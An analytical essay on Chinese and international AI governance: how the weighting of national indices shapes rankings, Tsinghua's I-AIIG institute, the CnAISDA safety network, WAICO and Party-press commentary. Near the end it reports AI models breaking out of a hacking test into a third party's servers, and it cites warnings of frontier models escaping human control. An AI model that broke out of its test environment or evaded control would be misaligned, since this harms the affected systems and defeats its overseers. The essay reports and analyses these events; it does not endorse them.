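The claim about misjudgement is weaker. Governments worry most about what a rival is building in secret, and Washington would learn almost nothing about a Chinese laboratory's unreleased models from a score based on published laws. Recognition of standards also needs more than a national score, because a regulator that accepts a foreign safety certificate has to trust the particular test behind it.

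Scores may well change how money is spent, but the money will go towards whatever earns points. If a framework rewards countries for having an AI strategy, governments will write more strategies, which are the kind of document the institute criticizes.

### Why the weights matter

The report proposes no indicators, weights or assessor, though these choices can decide the result. Suppose country A scores 80 on AI development and 40 on governance, and country B scores 50 and 70. With equal weights they tie at 60, so giving more weight to either measure would determine which country ranks first.

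| Method (invented example) | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 60 |
| 60% development, 40% governance | 64 | 58 |
| Geometric mean | 56.6 | 59.2 |

Both countries' scores stay the same in every row, and only the method of combining them changes. With equal weights, the countries tie. A leads if development gets more than half the weight, and B leads if it gets less. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two scores, penalises imbalance, so A's strength in development makes up for less of its weak governance.

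Some rankings are the same under all three methods. A country with scores of 85 and 75, for example, would always rank above both A and B. The ranking can change with the method when countries have different strengths, and those are often the comparisons governments care about most.

The institute holds that development and governance should advance together. That is a reason to use something like the geometric mean rather than an ordinary average, which lets a country make up for poor regulation with more patents. The institute doesn't discuss the choice between the two.

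### The yardsticks that already exist

The institute wrote as if no such framework existed, but Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2025) had released the second edition of one, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025*, four months earlier. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, is a board member of the national AI governance committee, which Xue chairs. The world lacks a measure that rival governments accept, which is harder to produce than another index.

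The AGILE Index covers 40 countries. It groups 43 indicators into 17 dimensions and those into four pillars: the level of AI development, the environment for governance, instruments such as laws and strategies, and effectiveness. The final score is the simple average of the pillars, so a quarter of it reflects research, infrastructure and industry rather than governance. This puts poorer countries further behind. Based on the published pillar averages, high-income countries score about 55 overall and the others about 45. Without the development pillar, the gap would shrink from 10 points to about 5.

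Some of the indicators are blunt. A country gets 100 points for having a national AI strategy and 0 for lacking one, but all 40 countries have one, so the indicator doesn't distinguish between them. A comprehensive AI law earns 100 points if it is in force and 50 if it is a draft. Vilas Dhar, president of the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, objects to this kind of counting in a foreword to the index by Adams and colleagues. He writes that the pressure to turn a commitment into protection can fade when nearly every government can point to one.

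In the 2025 edition, China rose to first place and the United States fell to second. Zeng and colleagues attribute the American fall mainly to a more lenient policy on AI legislation, such as the repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI. Yet when they describe their method, they still use the United States as their example of a country with a comprehensive law in force, so it is hard to tell how they scored it.

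A deeper limit of the AGILE Index is that, for much of its numerical data, it scores a country by its distance from the group average, with 50 points for an average result and 75 for one standard deviation above it. These scores show which countries are ahead but can't show whether any of them governs AI well enough, although the institute's main worry is that the whole world is falling behind the technology.

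Other indices give very different results. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Global AI Governance Index (2026)*, by a team mainly from Fudan University in Shanghai, gives equal weight to capability, responsibility, inclusiveness and sustainability. Adams and colleagues start from human rights, asking, for instance, whether people can get redress and whether governments disclose their own algorithms. They deduct points for evidence that a government uses AI systems with unacceptable risks.

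| Index | Countries or economies | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGILE Index (2025) | 40 | 1st | 2nd |
| Global AI Governance Index (2026) | 40 | 2nd | 1st |
| Global Index on Responsible AI (2026) | 135 | 42nd | 27th |

The larger sample explains part of the drop in the last row, but the choice of what to count also matters. Norway leads that index with 75.3 points, while the United States has 53.3 and China 43.6. The United States and China are almost level on AI policy, at 51.1 and 50.9, and China does better on trust and safety. The United States is far ahead, by 73.0 to 48.5, on "enabling conditions", the wider circumstances in which a country governs AI. Whether it has a clear lead over China or is nearly tied therefore depends on whether those conditions belong in a measure of AI governance.

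The Fudan index shows the same effect in China's favour. China ranks first on inclusiveness, and the index's measures of inclusiveness and sustainability include the supply of open-weight models and digital infrastructure aid to the Global South.

Stanford University's *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024), which compares countries' AI activity more broadly, lets users change the weights. This is a good way to find out whether a ranking depends on someone's preferences, but it doesn't provide a common standard, because two governments could each choose the weights that put them first.

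### Who would do the scoring?

China's national science programme and Beijing's city government funded the AGILE Index. Canadian and British public bodies funded much of the index by Adams and colleagues. Even if no funder interfered with either index, a government with a poor score would cite the funding as a reason to doubt it.

The report gives foreign readers some reason to doubt that the institute could measure AI governance itself. Its review of national policy says the United States and the EU have leaned towards deregulation. It presents American policy as a bid for technological dominance and says the EU faces a difficult balance between catching up and controlling risk. It describes China as integrating development with governance and wanting to narrow the global AI divide, and it lists no drawbacks of Chinese policy.

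China's "AI+" initiative, which promotes AI use across industry, raises the same problem of balance that the institute sees in Europe. Chinese officials had also slowed work on a general AI law, while the institute counts new AI laws in Japan and South Korea as progress.

Xue had openly criticised Chinese AI companies in 2024, but criticising state policy in a report under the institute's name is more sensitive. The omission fits the limits that Sheehan found in Chinese policy debate. The institute does word the four contradictions generally enough to include China, but an assessor would have to go further and publish low scores for named governments, including any for its own.

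### The institute's own index

The institute seems to have had a particular index in mind when it wrote the report, because the fourth recommendation refers to "the Index" though the report hasn't introduced one. According to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026), Xue presented the *World AI Capacity Index Report* as a consultation draft in Shanghai on 18 July 2026. The Fudan team had released its index at the same conference the day before.

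The draft uses data from 92 countries and covers knowledge creation, technology diffusion, value generation, strategic governance, regulatory capacity and adaptive learning. The institute's announcement gives no weights or ranking.

The subject has also shifted to AI capacity, which the draft defines as a country's ability to turn computing resources, data, talent and institutions into lasting economic and social value. A good regulator contributes to that, but the definition doesn't include risk, so a country might score well while neglecting a danger that hasn't yet harmed it.

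In 2025 the institute promised to show where each country's development and governance were out of balance. The draft instead combines the two in a single model. If that model produced one total with equal weights, countries A and B from the invented example would both score 60, and neither would learn what it needed to fix. The institute must have some separate measures, because it reports that development is outpacing governance in many countries. Those measures would be more useful to a ministry than the total, and the institute could still put them at the front of the final version.

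## 2025–2026: International roles and the judgement of outside analysts

Besides publishing reports, the institute helps represent China in international discussions of AI safety. During the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, it and the Shanghai Qizhi Institute hosted the launch of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes.

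### The launch in Paris

Days earlier, Liang (2025), a vice dean of the institute, had complained in *China shaping AI governance mechanism* that international talks on AI were too closed, and blamed Western countries for forming "exclusive circles". He added that many poorer countries lack infrastructure and skilled people, and that competition over standards has fragmented the system. He wanted an open forum within the UN. In spring 2026, when 16 Chinese organisations released a joint initiative on AI governance, Liang still warned of widening gaps between countries, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*.

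Liang also wrote that failure to develop "constitutes the greatest insecurity". This claim makes sense only with the broad Chinese idea of *anquan*. But if slow development is itself a security failure, a government can defend almost any new AI system as a contribution to security.

The document that CnAISDA presented in Paris was more specific about danger. It proposed the UN as the central forum, with national AI safety institutes sharing good practice, and called for ways to stop dangerous models from spreading. Singer and colleagues reprint it in English and Chinese. The English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version calls only for early warning. A threshold is more demanding because it sets in advance when a warning must be given. The Chinese translation of the *Science* paper was also weaker than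 the English.

Even the network's name changes with the audience. "Safety" precedes "development" in English, and the Chinese name reverses them.

CnAISDA's address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Its other members include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research bodies under the industry ministry. Several groups had apparently competed in 2024 to become China's AI safety institute, and making CnAISDA a network meant the government didn't have to choose between them. In mid-2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff or budget of its own, whereas the British institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

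Fu Ying, the institute's honorary president, became the network's main public voice. In the *South China Morning Post*, she answered Yoshua Bengio's warning that releasing powerful models openly could lead to catastrophe. She conceded that open models may be easier to misuse but argued that outsiders can find their faults more easily. Both points may be true, but finding a fault doesn't help much if thousands of people have already downloaded the model and nobody can recall it.

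### Two outside assessments

Four months before the launch, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest had examined which Chinese bodies foreign AI safety institutes should work with. For *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, they systematically reviewed public sources on government-linked institutions and compared their work on technical research and testing, standards, and international cooperation. They recommended I-AIIG only for international cooperation, because it does policy research but no technical testing. For testing, they preferred the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a think tank under the industry ministry.

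This seems right. A British team that wanted to compare ways of testing whether a model helps people make pathogens would learn little from the institute, though it might be a good host for a meeting on the subject. The method is limited because public sources show what an organisation publishes and whom it invites, but seldom whether officials listen to it.

Elmgren and Guest also thought Peng Cheng Laboratory less suitable for foreign engagement because of its close military links. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, sits on the institute's academic committee. His membership doesn't make the institute a military body, but a cautious foreign partner would want to know who takes part in any technical exchange.

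In June 2025 the two joined Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, on the fuller study of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. They judged Tsinghua to be the network's intellectual and organisational centre and thought its leading experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risk. Xue had signed two of the first three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Singer and colleagues also named him as the lead drafter of the 2024 working report on safety as a public good.

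The analysts were less sure of the government's motives. Because CnAISDA had few domestic functions and did not test models itself, they concluded that official support probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions.

There is fairly good evidence that the experts are sincere. They have repeated their warnings for years, to Chinese as well as foreign audiences. In Shanghai in 2024, Andrew Yao said that people would "be eliminated" if they did nothing about AI. The conclusion about the state is more speculative. A government that feared losing control of AI would presumably want someone to test for that risk, but some of CnAISDA's members already did such tests. The network's lack of a testing programme is therefore only weak evidence that the state is indifferent.

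The two assessments are also not independent, because Elmgren and Guest worked on both. Carnegie also has working ties with the institute. In July 2025 the two organisations helped host a closed workshop in Shanghai on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI, along with Concordia AI and others. Such contacts help analysts learn how a Chinese organisation works, but also give them a reason to hope that engagement succeeds. Singer and colleagues still didn't hide CnAISDA's weaknesses.

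### The Shanghai conference as a test

Singer and colleagues proposed judging CnAISDA's influence within China by whether the country's top leaders engaged seriously with frontier AI safety at the World AI Conference that July, and whether concrete commitments followed.

Premier Li Qiang said that people should always control AI, in a speech that Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found very similar to his remarks the year before. CnAISDA ran a three-hour plenary, the first of the conference's main sessions devoted explicitly to safety, and Xue took part. Huo Fupeng, of China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, used the plenary to confirm that the network had government support, which no official had done publicly before. The head of CAICT warned that people could misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

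CnAISDA released a new version of the voluntary pledge, with weaker commitments, that the institute later praised in its annual report. Companies still promised to have safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, and be transparent. The sixth promise, on frontier safety research, now also covered preventing risks in "frontier fields" but did not define those risks, and it no longer mentioned AI agents or robots. Companies also made a new seventh promise to join international discussions. The signatories' published examples of good practice were too general to show what any one company did.

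It isn't clear which companies signed. Concordia AI counted five new companies on top of the original 17, which included DeepSeek. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up to the Carnegie study, reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round.

The conference also issued a Global AI Governance Action Plan, with proposals for shared testing platforms and emergency responses but no named government body to carry them out. According to the follow-up, CnAISDA had so far taken little substantive action. The most solid technical work at the conference came from a CnAISDA member, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which worked with Concordia AI to publish a framework for managing severe risks and the results of testing 18 models against it. This counts in favour of the network, but the institute can't take credit for it.

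### Geneva, Shanghai and WAICO

On 6 July 2026 the institute and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance hosted an official side event in Geneva at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to I-AIIG (2026), nearly 200 people attended, including China's deputy permanent representative to the UN in Geneva, Kenya's technology envoy and Stuart Russell. The event was a small part of the dialogue, which drew more than 4,200 participants and representatives of over 170 countries by the count in *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an article by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS).

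Xue argued at the event that geopolitics should not limit scientific cooperation and that excluding researchers by nationality harms everyone. He proposed "safe zones" for joint work on subjects such as AI safety, more money for exchanges, and closer ties between national AI safety institutes.

Governments would have to agree on the boundaries of a safe zone. The United States put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, on a trade blacklist in March 2025. The listing does not ban non-commercial contact, but American researchers may avoid the academy because nobody has told them exactly what is allowed. A written exemption for an activity such as emergency planning would help them more than a general call for openness.

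On 18 July the institute held its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China had just launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body. More than 300 people attended, including a former president of Mongolia and the head of the UN Development Programme. According to I-AIIG, Xue told them that the question had moved from whether to govern AI to how to govern it.

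Xiao Qian addressed part of that question in an interview published five days later in the overseas edition of People's Daily (2026). She described AI as an increasingly important participant in decisions on medicine, credit and public services, though it rarely has the last word. For decisions that affect life, basic rights or major public interests, she wanted people to make a real judgement and have enough time to do so. The time requirement is valuable because a doctor with 20 seconds to approve each diagnosis is formally in charge but in practice will accept whatever the machine recommends.

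Xiao's key term is ambiguous. The newspaper prints the English phrase "human-in-the-loop", which usually means that a person must approve each decision. The Chinese phrase beside it, 人在环上, literally means "human on the loop", a looser arrangement in which a person supervises and can intervene. Xiao insists on real human judgement, which suggests she meant the stricter version, at least for grave decisions.

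She would also divide responsibility among the developers, suppliers of data, operators and users of a system. This is fairer than blaming whoever used it last, but it could leave an injured patient facing four parties that blame each other. Xiao acknowledged that no country, including China, has a mature way of assigning responsibility, and that the burden of proof is unsettled. One answer would be to require the hospital to compensate the patient first and let it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

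That October, Xue (2026) responded to WAICO in *人工智能全球治理的现状与机遇*, which he signed as dean of Tsinghua's Schwarzman College rather than as head of the institute. He wrote that global governance lacks a "middle layer" with both legitimacy and the power to carry out decisions. The UN has legitimacy but acts slowly, summits can set an agenda but can't bind anyone, and companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. He called WAICO an important step towards filling the gap. By then it had 29 founding members and eight that joined later.

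He suggested that WAICO begin with a framework for countries to accept each other's safety tests and large-scale training in the use of open-source models, drawing on the popularity of Chinese ones. Combining the two projects might lead foreign developers to doubt WAICO's neutrality, because it would promote Chinese models in developing countries while helping to decide which safety tests are accepted.

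Xue accused unnamed countries of using AI exports to make others dependent. Chinese open-source models partly reduce this dependence because users can run and modify their own copies, but those users may still rely on Chinese companies for updates and training. WAICO could reduce suspicion that China also seeks such dependence by teaching people to use models from several countries and letting outside experts choose the tests.

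Xue left the most sensitive subjects to direct talks between major powers. He expected the first priority for China and the United States to be a system for notifying each other of risks from frontier models. In November, President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on some "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's short record of the meeting gives little further detail. It is therefore unclear whether the guardrails include Xue's system.

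Such a system would need someone to answer the call. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says that in both countries, the people who know most about testing models often lack authority, and those with authority lack the specialist skill. The institute can't fill either role, but it could help the two sides work out who should.

### Hopeful and sceptical readings

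Some foreign observers see the statements of the institute's leaders as a good sign. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from MIRI, an American group that wants to halt the race to superintelligence, cites the worries of Xue, Yao and Zeng Yi, whom it identifies as leaders of CnAISDA. It wrongly dates the network's founding to June 2025. These worries are well documented, but according to Singer and colleagues, the three hold a minority position in a policy debate that is mostly about growth and competitiveness.

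In September 2026, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at the American company Anthropic described. Weeks later, however, Thorbecke (2026) noted in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* that Beijing had dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" and saw calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back.

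The two accounts are compatible, because a government can prepare for accidents and still refuse to slow down, especially if it thinks it is behind. Xue's October essay cited the worries of Anthropic's chief executive and his call for a pause as evidence of rising concern, but did not say whether China should pause too.

Matt Sheehan's position allows for this mixture of worry and rivalry. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) repeated his 2024 recommendation to pursue safety "in parallel" and called this approach modest but vital.

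### Access, wording and effect

Xue's advisory posts get him a hearing, but they don't show which of his advice officials took.

CnAISDA is better evidence, because a small group of experts wanted a Chinese counterpart to the foreign institutes and the government backed a network based at their university. The institute clearly had a part in this, since it hosted the launch. It is harder to tell how large that part was, because Yao's computer science institute and Fu's security centre are also at Tsinghua.

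Singer and colleagues saw a possible sign of wider influence in an April 2025 study session on AI held by the Politburo, the Party's 24 most senior officials. The official summary called for "technical monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response". But the expert known to have briefed the session was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University. According to Concordia AI, Zheng had not spoken publicly about frontier safety before. He may have read the Tsinghua scholars' work, but there is no record of it.

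Official concern also grew through technical committees. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found more concern about loss of control and misuse of open-source models in the September 2025 version of China's AI safety framework. They describe the framework as the view of technical experts and policy advisers, a much larger group than the institute.

Shared phrases are tempting evidence, but the dates matter.

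| Wording | Earlier use | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Agile governance | Expert committee, 2019 | Chair's statement at the World AI Conference, 2026 |
| AI always under human control | Expert committee, 2021 | *Qiushi*, 2026 |
| Technical monitoring, risk warning, emergency response | Politburo session, April 2025 | Xue's essay, October 2026 |

Agile governance is the strongest case for the institute's influence, because Xue has promoted the idea for years. Xiao quoted the 2026 statement in her interview. But the term is older than the institute, and officials can use it without changing any rules. The principle of human control is too common to trace to anyone. In the last row, Xue took the wording from the Party and presented it as China's established position.

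The same caution applies to a November 2026 essay in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that people did not intend and even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Qing did not call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

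The essay resembles the one Xue had published five weeks earlier. Both criticise fragmented institutions, weak enforcement and rivalry between states, and argue for avoiding a new "historical injustice" to poorer countries. Much of the overlap probably comes from a speech Xi gave in July, which both essays build on. Xue wrote about loss of control, but not about an intelligence explosion. The warning about survival is closer to the *Science* paper he signed in 2024, though by 2026 Chinese editors could find that idea in many places.

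In July, Zhong Yan (2026) described an American accident in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website. OpenAI models had broken out of a hacking test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, according to Zhong. The commentary cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that people lose control of AI, and Yann LeCun's view that such fears are exaggerated. No one from the institute appears in the piece.

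Xue and Qing also disagree about where to begin. Xue wants WAICO's first working groups to deal with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control. Qing proposes building trust through less sensitive projects such as climate warnings and disaster relief, according to the recommendations that *Qiushi*'s website reposted on 27 November.
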